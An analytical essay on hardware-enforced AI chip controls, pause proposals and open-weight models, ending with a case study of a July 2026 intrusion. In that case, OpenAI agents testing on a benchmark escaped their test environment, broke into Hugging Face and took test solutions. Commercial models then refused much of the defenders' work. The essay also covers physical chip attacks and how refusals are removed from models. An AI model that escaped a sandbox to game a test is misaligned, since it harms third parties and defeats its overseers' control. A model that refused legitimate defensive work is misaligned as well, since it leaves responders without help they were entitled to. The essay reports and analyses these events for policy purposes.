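In his April 2026 assessment, Ansari rates hardware off-switches, flexHEG and hardware-enforced licences as "requires R&D", meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototypes. He puts on-chip metering in the same category. He rates chips with built-in networking limits lower, as speculative, although limits on the equipment that connects chips could come sooner.

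Petrie was more optimistic in 2024. He thought a team could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and manufacturers could deploy it within a year, including on chips already sold. The H100 already has two of the features his design needs, a start-up check that its firmware is genuine and a block on returning to older versions. He expected a more secure hardware version to take two to four years. Two years after his paper, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as a research problem.

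Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues at CNAS that the hardware versions would take leading chip firms 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. If those firms began in earnest now, the chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and widespread between 2032 and 2034. Ansari worries that a few companies will continue to dominate advanced chipmaking for only about that long. After that, a government that wanted such features would have fewer ways to make every manufacturer include them.

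Most of the unsolved problems arise because the owner has physical access to the chip. Existing security features protect cloud customers from one another, but RAND's researchers note that these features don't protect the processor itself from physical attack. Ansari distinguishes attackers by their resources. Companies trying to save money would mostly look for software flaws, which current techniques can largely address. A well-funded criminal group could use commercially available equipment to disturb a chip's power supply while it checks a licence, making the check give the wrong result. A state could cut a chip open and rewire it with an ion beam. It couldn't do that to thousands of chips, so the more serious danger is that it plants a weakness during manufacture that every chip in the production run would share.

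In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes making physical attacks harder by scattering thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block checks for a current licence and prevents some essential operation without one, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave room for defences against power disturbances and similar attacks, based on the experience of companies that make smartcards and payment terminals.

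FlexHEG concentrates its defences in one enclosure, which is easier to harden but leaves a single point of failure. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the chip would slow down when all its traffic passes through the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a certification process, like the one for existing security hardware, to assure users that the guarantee processor contains no backdoor. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security.

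Baker and colleagues list further open problems. For example, engineers need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design, and a way to confirm from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared. Baker and colleagues found a plausible approach to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical checks until there is substantial progress on these problems. In the meantime, they would rely more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

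Ansari argues that a chip doesn't have to be tamper-proof if cheating costs companies and criminals more than compliance, and if a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence for inspectors to find. That standard may be good enough for a treaty, but it is less reassuring for a licence meant to stop a smuggled chip from working, because inspectors would have to find the chip before they could examine it.

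### Could chip checks keep open weights available?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that debates over open models pose the wrong choice. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so downloadable weights are one of their few ways to have advanced AI under their own control. He argues that if governments restrict the weights, users will turn to unmonitored tools, foreign cloud services or smuggled chips, and oversight will get worse. He would rather leave the weights in wide circulation and put the checks where the models run. Chips would send signed statements about what they are doing (attestation) and limit the compute available to work without such a statement. An international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system.

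O'Gara and colleagues also argue, on commercial grounds, that governments would have less reason to block chip sales to countries that are neither allies nor adversaries if they could be sure how the chips were used. An enforced cluster cap, like location checks, might therefore help defenders abroad, for example by making it easier for a Malaysian hospital to buy chips.

Gomes's proposal is difficult to apply to published weights because they are an ordinary file that will run on any chip with enough memory. He acknowledges that people already run compressed models on consumer hardware, and lists older chips among the problems of the transition. A new rule would reach the millions of AI chips already in use only through firmware updates, which their owners might refuse. Chip checks could therefore help against very large-scale misuse of open models, such as running tens of thousands of copies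 at once, but much less against a few people with a few servers.

Petrie and colleagues describe a tighter arrangement called controlled deployment. The developer encrypts the weights so that only approved flexHEG devices can read them, and the model runs there with its safeguards in place. The user gets private access that the developer can't withdraw, and the developer knows that nobody can strip out the safeguards. A hospital would no longer have to send the records of a break-in to someone else's server, which is its main worry. But it couldn't inspect the weights, adapt them freely or move them to other machines, so controlled deployment is better understood as a new way to distribute closed models than as a form of open release.

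### Who signs the licences

The opposing fear is that a system built to stop dangerous training runs could later restrict any model. Whoever holds the signing key can remotely remove models from the approved list, lower the size limit for exempt clusters or stop renewing a particular owner's licences. If every new chip carried a list of approved code, officials could enforce a ban on Chinese open models by leaving GLM and Kimi off it. BIS justified its 2025 exemption for published weights only "for now", which shows that governments expect to revisit such decisions.

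Petrie and colleagues admit that a global regime would have "significant potential for abuse", and offer a few safeguards. One is to require signatures from several states, so that none could act alone. Another is a baseline set of rules that stays in force when a licence expires and always permits small clusters. They compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It would make the cluster cap from the three-user example permanent.

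Making the baseline permanent is the hard part, because nobody could then fix a loophole in it. But if somebody can change it, the promise depends on that person's restraint. Dalrymple's original concept would have solved this by having the chip reject any future rule that required it to report to the authorities, but he and his co-authors now think early versions are unlikely to achieve this. They conclude that the best protection may be to use flexHEG only for proving claims, with no forced updates. Baker and colleagues likewise advise caution about any checking system that doubles as an enforcement tool.

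That advice seems right for anyone who cares about open models. A chip that can prove how many operations went into a training run gives regulators much of what they need to deal with a large laboratory, which they can find and penalise. Automatic shutdown adds most against smugglers and other people whom the law can't reach, but it also makes every lawful owner depend on the renewal system. Someone who kept the licence servers offline until owners' stocks of licences ran out would stop their chips, including those in hospitals, without breaking into any owner's systems. Nvidia objected to kill switches in 2025 on related grounds, calling them permanent flaws and a gift to hackers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The company has an obvious interest in unrestricted sales, but its concern is reasonable.

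Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who designed chips in his earlier career as a physicist, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he intends to introduce a stricter bill than the Chip Security Act next year. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), the bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip would need a valid licence before it could connect. The Chip Security Act does not require operating licences.

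*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, 2025) describes an earlier form of the plan, under which chips would not have started up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. Foster acknowledged that this would be harder to build than location checks. Such a law wouldn't affect a hospital in Ohio, but a hospital in Malaysia would depend on American approval for as long as it used the chips. If the new bill covers all advanced GPUs, both hospitals would need an exemption, and Bot Mutiny's account of the plan doesn't mention one.

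## A proposal to combine open defence with a hardware pause

Vitalik Buterin has proposed an operating licence for large-scale AI hardware. Each week, either all the hardware covered by the scheme would get permission to keep running, or none of it would. Buterin also devised defensive acceleration (d/acc), so he is arguing for both hardware controls and open defence.

### What defensive acceleration favours

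Buterin introduced d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay that defends technological progress but singles out AI as needing unusual care. Unchained quotes his complaint that both sides of the AI debate have far too many plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and the "acc" for acceleration. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) summarises d/acc as building technologies that shift the balance from attack towards defence, without handing more power to central authorities. His examples include wastewater monitoring that detects a new virus early, air filters, vaccine instructions that any modern medical facility could follow, and software that a computer can prove correct.

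He wants many people to have these tools for two main reasons. The first is that the authorities may themselves be the source of the danger. He points to Covid, when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne and research funded by major governments may have started the pandemic. The second is that decentralised societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easier, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or accept a protector who then stays in power permanently.

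Buterin's d/acc favours tools that are naturally more useful for protecting than for destroying, so it does not justify publishing every AI model. An air filter easily meets that standard, but an open-weight model that finds software flaws may not. Buterin also criticises enthusiasts for "decentralized AI" who pay too little attention to defence.

### Liability first

The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most convincing came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that there would be time to build good defences if strong AI were fifty years away, but that human-level AI looked more like three years away and superintelligence another three, so governments would also have to slow dangerous technologies. In 2025 he responded by proposing two measures, the second being a hardware pause that he would use only if the first proved too weak.

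The first measure is legal liability for harm. Buterin would put it mainly on users, who decide what a model does, and partly on the companies that deploy and develop models. He suggests treating liability as a tax on control. A developer may build something it doesn't control, but if it keeps control, it must use some of it for public purposes. This favours open release, since a developer that publishes its weights gives up control. He accepts that liability for deployers would do little about open models, but expects the most powerful models to be closed anyway.

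He would also consider making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Under such a rule, both companies could have been liable if the break-ins had led to a catastrophe. This seems harsh, but it would give hospitals and power companies a financial reason to install better defences, and so create demand for the tools d/acc is supposed to supply.

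Lawsuits don't deter armies, though, and safety laws usually exempt them. Buterin thinks armies are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

### The weekly signature

His second measure is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Factories would add a small trusted chip to industrial-scale AI hardware, but not to consumer hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received a weekly signature from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.

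Each licence described in the previous section is written for a particular chip. Buterin's signatures would not be tied to any device, so one short message would unlock all covered hardware worldwide. An owner with an isolated network could presumably carry the message in on a memory stick. The signers wouldn't need to know who owns a chip or which model it runs, and they couldn't cut off a single hospital or enforce a ban on Chinese open models.

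This arrangement is mainly meant to prevent exemptions. When a government orders data centres to shut down, officials can excuse the army and its contractors. With a shared signature, an army that wants to keep its chips running has to let its rivals' chips run too. The three bodies could still cheat by secretly giving an unpublished signature to a favoured army. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof (a proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim) that the signature has appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers.

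Because all three signatures are necessary, any one of the bodies can stop everything. That makes a pause easy to start, but it also makes accidents likely. Suppose each body misses its deadline by mistake once in a thousand weeks. With three bodies and 52 weeks, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is

$$1 - 0.999^{156} \approx 14\%$$

or about one in seven. A grace period of a few weeks would remove most of this risk, but it would delay a real pause by the same amount.

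A covered device stops completely without a signature, so the 1–10% of computing power that survives has to come from hardware outside the scheme, namely consumer devices and industrial chips made before the rule. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, nobody discards old chips and every new industrial chip carries the lock, the older chips still make up 10% of the total after 3.3 years and 1% after 6.6 years. Ansari cites an estimate that the first chips with secure licensing hardware will arrive in mid-2028 at the earliest, so a 90% cut would not be possible before late 2031.

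Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do about five years earlier. He thinks the delay is worthwhile because a year of work under wartime urgency can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. He thinks an AI takeover would rely on hacked computers, engineered disease or mass persuasion, and he wants to use the time to build defences against all three.

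### What would still run

Buterin's objection to safeguards inside models helps explain why he would rather control hardware. In March 2026 he called such guardrails "very fragile" and warned that relying on them could lead to calls for a ban on open-source AI, according to TodayOnChain. His reasoning is sound, because if public safety depends on models refusing harmful requests, every published model is a risk, since anyone can remove its refusals. A lock on chips works however the model was trained. He has also put about $40 million into open defensive technology, MEXC reports.

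Buterin's own computers are a good test of how much AI a defender would have during a pause. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026) describes running open models from Alibaba's Qwen family on three consumer machines. Buterin finds anything below 50 tokens per second too slow to be worth using.

| Machine | 35-billion-weight model | 122-billion-weight model |
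|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an Nvidia 5090 (24 GB) | 90 tokens per second | Does not fit |
| Laptop with an AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro (128 GB) | 51 | 18 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark desktop (128 GB) | 60 | 22 |

By his standard, only the smaller model is practical. It wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake on the first attempt, and he thinks laptop models already handle bounded tasks such as transcription and summarising well. But it failed at a harder piece of cryptographic programming, and he eventually sent the problem to Claude, Anthropic's closed model, which solved it immediately. He considers laptops and the smaller model too weak to run an independent agent that keeps improving a codebase. A defender who has to find and repair flaws in a large system needs something close to such an agent.

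For difficult work, Buterin recommends calling a stronger remote model while hiding the user's identity and private data. Those remote models run on the industrial hardware that he proposes to lock. During a pause, he would have only his laptop, and a school district would also have only its own computers. He tested models from early 2026, and newer small models will be better, but a trillion-weight model compressed to 4 bits per weight needs 500 gigabytes, about four times the memory of his largest machine.

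A hospital with thirteen H100s is a harder case. Buterin separates industrial from consumer hardware without drawing a precise line, but the hospital's H100s are the same product that a frontier laboratory uses, and the factory would have to install the lock before anyone knew who the buyer was. If the hospital's chips were new enough to have the lock, they would stop working during a pause.

Buterin could spare the hospital by letting small clusters run unsigned. The pause would still stop large training runs, but people could keep running models at scale. A laboratory could divide 100,000 H100s into 781 groups of 128, each with room for nine copies of a trillion-weight model, and keep about 7,000 copies working. Buterin wants the pause partly for a fast-moving contest between humans and a runaway AI, in which thousands of working copies could matter as much as a new training run. In that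 contest, the exemption could also let the hospital's attacker keep running.

Whether a pause would leave defenders worse off therefore depends on who is attacking. If the threat is an AI running in data centres, the pause stops both the attacker and the defenders' best tools, which probably helps the defenders overall. If the threat is a criminal group using small models, hijacked consumer machines or old chips, the group loses less than the companies it attacks, which may depend on AI services for monitoring and repairs.

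Much of what d/acc favours would survive a pause, though. Air filters, vaccines and software repairs that are already installed don't need a running model. This suggests that defenders should use strong models to harden their systems *before* a pause, so that they need less AI during one. The hardening that Buterin wants done during the pause is harder to reconcile with the plan than it was in January 2025, because programmers now rely so heavily on AI that they would start their year of wartime effort just after losing most of their tools. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own model.

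### Objections and replies

One critic told Buterin that cutting computing power by 90–99% was naive without military enforcement, and that such enforcement would clearly never happen. Coinlive reports that he agreed the task was daunting but said that almost all proposals for dealing with strong AI are difficult. That is a fair reply to critics who claim to have an easier plan, but it leaves open who would make an unwilling state install the locks. His essay mentions random inspections, which can find violations but not correct them.

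In December 2025 Buterin applied the same distinction between large and small systems to Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a halt to building large AI data centres. He answered that it would be better to build the pause button now and keep it for an emergency. Basu (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI Data Centres*, reports that he wanted policymakers to distinguish huge clusters from small or decentralised systems. Sanders still announced a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). A halt to construction would be milder for defenders than Buterin's emergency cut in one way, because it would leave every existing chip running. But it would start at once and make computing power scarcer for everyone, including people who run open models.

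Another objection is that AI will probably design many of the defences, and the most capable AIs could produce poor defences or none if they were working together against human interests. Open models would help with this only if people could train several strong, independent ones, and a pause would interrupt that kind of training.

### Treaties that cap training

Other proposals limit the computing power used to train a model, and so restrict people who run models less. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup>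 operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a monitored facility, at first with inspectors who have physical access to the chips. The treaty would also restrict research into better training algorithms, because these would let developers get round the cap.

People could go on using current AI. The hospital's thirteen H100s fall under the limit of 16, so it could keep running its security model without an inspector. At peak speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so exempting groups of that size would weaken the pause only slightly. The university in the earlier example, which fine-tunes the same model on 64 H100s for ten days, would need a monitored facility and approval, since its run could use 5.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

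The treaty would affect new open models much more. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so nobody could legally train either model again. A training cap doesn't stop a developer from publishing a smaller model, but the restrictions on research could stop the developer from publishing the method. Defenders would mostly be left with the models that existed when the treaty began. This has one advantage for them, because attackers would be left with the same models and repaired flaws would stay repaired.

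Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise aim their "Compute Pause Button" at training above a threshold, and combine limits inside chips with a global chip registry, export controls and production quotas. They would revise the threshold as algorithms improve, so regulators could lower it if a developer matched an earlier model's benchmark results with less computing power. A falling threshold would keep new open models at roughly the same ability from year to year. Under BIS's 2025 weight rule, by contrast, better algorithms could never lower the threshold. The proposal also lists "model locking" among its hardware controls and aims to restrict which models people deploy. If locked chips ran only approved models, regulators could block an open model after its publication without recalling copies.

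In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) targets a smaller number of developers. He starts from a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would rise over time, and suggests that regulators could eventually approve frontier training runs in advance. They could also decide, after independent tests, whether a developer may deploy a high-risk model. Only countries with certified regulation could import advanced chips. Of the three designs, only this one has an explicit approval step at release, and approval would be harder to get for an open model than for a closed one. A hospital in a country without certified regulation would also struggle to buy chips, even for harmless uses.

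| Proposal | What it stops | Thirteen H100s running a published model | New open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | All locked industrial hardware, for 1–2 years | Stop, if they have the lock | Developers may publish, but can't train large ones during a pause |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Keep running | Only small ones |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above a threshold that can fall | Keep running, unless model locking excludes the model | Only those below the threshold |
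| Belfield | Frontier training and release without approval | Keep running, if the country may import chips | Large ones would need permission |

The treaty proposed by MIRI, the organisation most opposed to AI progress, would leave present-day defenders better equipped than the emergency pause proposed by Buterin, the inventor of d/acc. MIRI's treaty would allow running models but forbid large training runs, so somebody would have to check what the chips are doing. Buterin's signature doesn't distinguish between uses, so it needs no inspector, and he would accept losing useful AI for a year or two to avoid creating one. MIRI's researchers concede that their agreement opens some pathways to authoritarian rule, though they think it opens fewer than the present course does.

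Buterin also argues that caps on training go out of date. California's SB-1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety tests for models that cost over $100 million to train. He didn't think it threatened open source, but he thought its threshold aged badly, because DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million and newer models shifted computing power from training to running. A cut in all industrial computing power would work whether developers used it to train models or to run them. The treaties try to keep up by revising their thresholds and, in MIRI's case, by restricting research.

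This reflects a disagreement about how much defence can achieve. Buterin wants a pause of a year or two because he thinks a hardened society could survive what comes next. MIRI's researchers would halt development for as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, potentially decades. Over decades, Buterin's rule that a laptop catches up in about five years becomes a serious problem for any treaty, and MIRI's researchers warn that monitoring gets harder as hardware spreads.

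### The July 2026 letter

The ability to slow AI became a mainstream demand on 28 July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints it with 1,224 signatures, and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask Washington to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. The Decoder notes that they want the ability to slow development and don't call for a pause now. This is close to Buterin's position that the world should have the ability to pause before deciding whether to use it.

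The letter doesn't choose a tool, but its focus on automated research affects the choice. Automated researchers would use a great deal of computing power to run models and small experiments. A cap on the size of each training run might not slow them much, but a cut in total computing power would. The letter also asks the US government to join an international effort, while Buterin distrusts schemes in which one side limits the other and wants limits that apply equally to everyone.

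OpenAI backed both this letter and the July letter on open weights, and its endorsement lists the open-source community among those who should help develop the tools. After the Hugging Face break-in, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden", Axios reports. Buterin had made the same case for a pause eighteen months earlier. Nate Soares of MIRI was less impressed by the letter. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he asked what good security measures would be against machines that improve themselves. If he is right, extra time for hardening would be of little use.

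The US government already had some ways to hold back particular models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Officials couldn't have suspended downloaded copies of Kimi K3 this way, so chip controls will look more attractive to them as open models get stronger.

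In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws proposed a simpler approach in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), calling on all frontier laboratories to immediately adopt a mutually agreed pacing framework. A voluntary agreement would not restrict chips or published weights, so defenders could keep working as they do now. But it would depend on every leading laboratory joining, including the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models.

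## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, the security team at the model-sharing company Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in after commercial American models refused much of the work. This is one of the clearest cases of a defender turning to an open model because a closed one wouldn't do the job. The intruders turned out to be closed models belonging to OpenAI.

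### The break-in

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The company had reduced their refusals on cyber tasks and left off the filters that guard its public products to find the upper limit of their abilities. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents found a previously unknown flaw in third-party software there, used it to get online, and searched Hugging Face for material about the test.

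Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. The activity the company could recover runs from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 on Monday 13 July. The agents first took over a machine outside both companies and used it as a base. They then entered Hugging Face through the system that processes uploaded datasets and from there reached its internal network. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to contain ExploitGym and similar challenges.

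Early reports described a second break-in, at the cloud company Modal Labs. Hugging Face has since clarified that Modal's own infrastructure was never compromised (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The agents used a service that one of Modal's customers had left open to the internet.

Hugging Face interpreted the whole episode as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI largely agreed, saying that its models had fixated on solving ExploitGym and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. It asked two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour.

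OpenAI says its own security team discovered the anomalous activity, but Forlini cites a Reuters report that employees saw the first signs over the weekend of 18 July, after Hugging Face had gone public. The people responding to the intrusion therefore did not know which model they faced or whether a person was directing it.

### Reading 17,600 actions

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort the security alerts from its systems, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that correlating several of these alerts exposed the intruders. SANS, a security training institute, published an account by Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem that the responders reviewed. He writes that the agents' early probing showed up as weak signals, each too minor to escalate alone. The human response may have been slower than the software. The agents moved through Hugging Face's clusters over a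 weekend, and the company's list of repairs includes a change to make serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The responders then had to work out what the agents had done. They recovered about 17,600 actions, more than 160 per hour of the attack, partly from logs that the agents had left on the outside machine. Most of the actions had failed, but an investigator still has to read an action to know that it failed. At one minute each, one analyst would need 293 hours, or about seven working weeks, to read them all. The agents had also encrypted much of what they sent.

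Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyze the logs. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The team also deciphered most of the encrypted material with open-weight models, mainly Z.AI's GLM-5.2. The company says the log analysis took hours, where such work usually takes days. Nobody did the same work by hand for comparison, but the seven-week figure makes the claim credible, since even a team of ten would have needed most of a week.

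The agents had scattered benchmark code around the systems, and Lee writes that even after the analysis, the responders couldn't tell it from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. They rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies. GLM-5.2 made it much quicker to understand the attack, but making the machines safe again was still slow and expensive.

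### The refusals

The team tried leading commercial models before GLM-5.2. The work meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked many of the requests. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and quotes Hugging Face's statement that they "refused a large part of that work", so some of the requests evidently went through.

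A responder who pastes in malicious code and asks what it does sends the same text as a criminal who has just bought that code and wants to know how to use it. Chips can't tell defensive from criminal use either, as Petrie and colleagues found. A hosted provider has more information than a chip, because it knows which account sent the request and could ask for evidence, but that knowledge doesn't seem to have changed the outcome in this case.

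Willison quotes an Anthropic statement saying that cyber requests flagged by Fable's safeguards go to Opus 4.8, an older model. This fallback seems to have been of limited use to Hugging Face, since Opus also refused.

The providers also had recent reasons to be strict. The export-control action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June followed reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Officials held back GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI could show that its cyber safeguards were robust. A company that has just lost a product for several weeks because its filters were too weak will probably make them too strict.

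The problem also arises outside emergencies. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter that the education company DeepLearning.AI published after the incident, reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused security requests from its own team. One request was for a routine security scan that involved no stolen credentials or live attack.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience with the refusals was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in an interview with Forlini a few days later, calling hosted models dangerous to rely on during an attack because they may refuse to examine malicious code or flag the responder's account. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, went further still and argued that American companies shouldn't limit their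 models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble.

Sacks has a point where the open model is about as capable as the closed one, because an attacker whom the closed model refuses can use the open one instead. Forlini cites a Business Insider report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* makes a narrower claim, that GLM-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort matched Opus 4.8 running without extended reasoning on one leaderboard for agents. Refusals by Opus 4.8 may therefore withhold little from a determined attacker. Fable 5 is a stronger model, and its safeguards still withhold capabilities that no downloadable model has. Removing those safeguards for everyone would help attackers as well as responders.

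On 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders, and urged other defenders to apply. Forlini's report naming Anthropic's models includes no comment from Anthropic. Lee considers such arrangements a poor plan for emergencies: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is."

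### Which advantage needs open weights?

Hugging Face reported that, because it ran GLM-5.2 itself, the model did the work without being blocked and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems.

A defender can get the first benefit without open weights. Developers choose how strictly their closed models refuse, and OpenAI's agents were closed models running with reduced refusals. A provider could offer the same setting to a hospital's security team. Open weights would also make the team independent of the provider, which could otherwise require advance approval or suspend its account. Developers train refusals into open models too, but a team could remove them with a little fine-tuning, as researchers did with Llama 2.

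To keep the data in-house, the responder needs a copy of the model's weights on a machine it controls. In principle, a developer could install a closed model on a customer's servers, but it would have to either trust the customer not to copy the weights or use something like the encrypted "controlled deployment" that Petrie and colleagues propose, which needs hardware that nobody has built. For now, this second benefit is tied much more closely to open weights than the first.

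The incident is better evidence for the first, however. Hugging Face's responders first submitted the material to commercial services, so the need to keep it private can't have been decisive for them. They noticed the privacy benefit after the refusals forced them to switch. A hospital whose logs contain patient records might never have been free to try the commercial services, but this case doesn't test that.

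Renting chips to run an open model is a middle option for a defender. *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*, an entry in Hugging Face's catalogue of hosted models, offers a private copy of GLM-5.2 for $22 an hour, or $528 a day. A customer would avoid Anthropic's and OpenAI's refusals, and Z.AI would not see the data, but the data would still be on someone else's computer.

### One server

In its disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that it ran GLM-5.2 on its "own infrastructure" but did not name the chips. The published instructions for running the model narrow down the hardware it must have needed.

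GLM-5.2 has about 743 billion weights but uses only about 39 billion of them to produce each token. A computer running it therefore needs enough memory for all the weights but does only about a twentieth of the arithmetic that the full size suggests. At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 743 gigabytes. vLLM's *GLM-5.2*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, recommends a single server with eight H200s or eight H20s. At 141 gigabytes per chip, the server has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves about 385 for the model's working memory. For the full context of a million tokens, the guide recommends eight B200s.

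Nvidia also publishes a version that compresses most of the weights further, to about 465 gigabytes. Nvidia tested it on B200s and B300s, and Hugging Face's catalogue offers it on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards with 768 gigabytes of memory in total. The responders may have used a different configuration, but Hugging Face had this one ready to deploy.

The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832. For a server with eight of them,

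$$8 \times 15{,}832 = 126{,}656$$

The remote-access rule of November 2026 has a threshold of 12,000,000, which makes a convenient yardstick:

$$\frac{126{,}656}{12{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.06\%$$

The rule covers data centres that serve companies from China and embargoed countries, so even if it had existed in July, it would not have applied to an American company investigating a break-in on its own machines. The threshold matters here only as the scale at which US officials start to worry about a customer's access to chips.

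| Eight-chip server | TPP per chip | TPP of the server | Share of 12,000,000 | Servers needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 18,944 | 0.16% | 634 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 126,656 | 1.06% | 95 |
| B200 | about 40,000 | about 317,000 | 2.6% | 38 |

The B200 figures use Epoch AI's conversion of about 2.5 H100s per B200. A frontier training run on 100,000 H100s would use 12,500 times the computing power of the H200 server.

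The H20 row is the most informative because Nvidia designed that chip to stay within American limits on sales to China. The vLLM guide reports that eight H20s can produce more than 70 tokens per second for a single request. If analyzing each of the 17,600 actions took 300 tokens of output, the total would be about 5.3 million tokens. The eight chips could write that in about 21 hours if they handled one request at a time, and in much less if they handled several at once. Even chips slowed to meet US limits could therefore have finished this kind of investigation within a day.

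Most of the chip-level proposals would not restrict a server like this. An exemption for clusters of up to 128 chips would cover all three rows. MIRI's draft treaty would let an owner keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, which would exempt the H200 server, which counts as eight, but not the B200 server, which counts as about 20. Buterin's weekly signature requirement would stop any of them during a pause if their chips had the lock.

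Controls on training would have mattered more. Interconnects reports that Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them commercially. That was 23 days before the attack began. If a chip shortage had delayed the model by a month, Hugging Face would have had to use an older one. By late July, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models, which would have prevented an American defender from using GLM-5.2 at all. An American open model might have done the job as well, but Hugging Face doesn't mention trying one in its disclosure.

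### How far the case generalises

The basic facts are fairly well established. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, and Lee tells readers to discount his enthusiasm because he co-wrote the post-mortem. But OpenAI, which sells closed models, confirms that Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing the attack with open models when the two companies made contact. The refusals are harder to assess because Hugging Face hasn't published the requests that the commercial models blocked, so outsiders can't judge whether rewording them or splitting them into smaller pieces would have got more answers.

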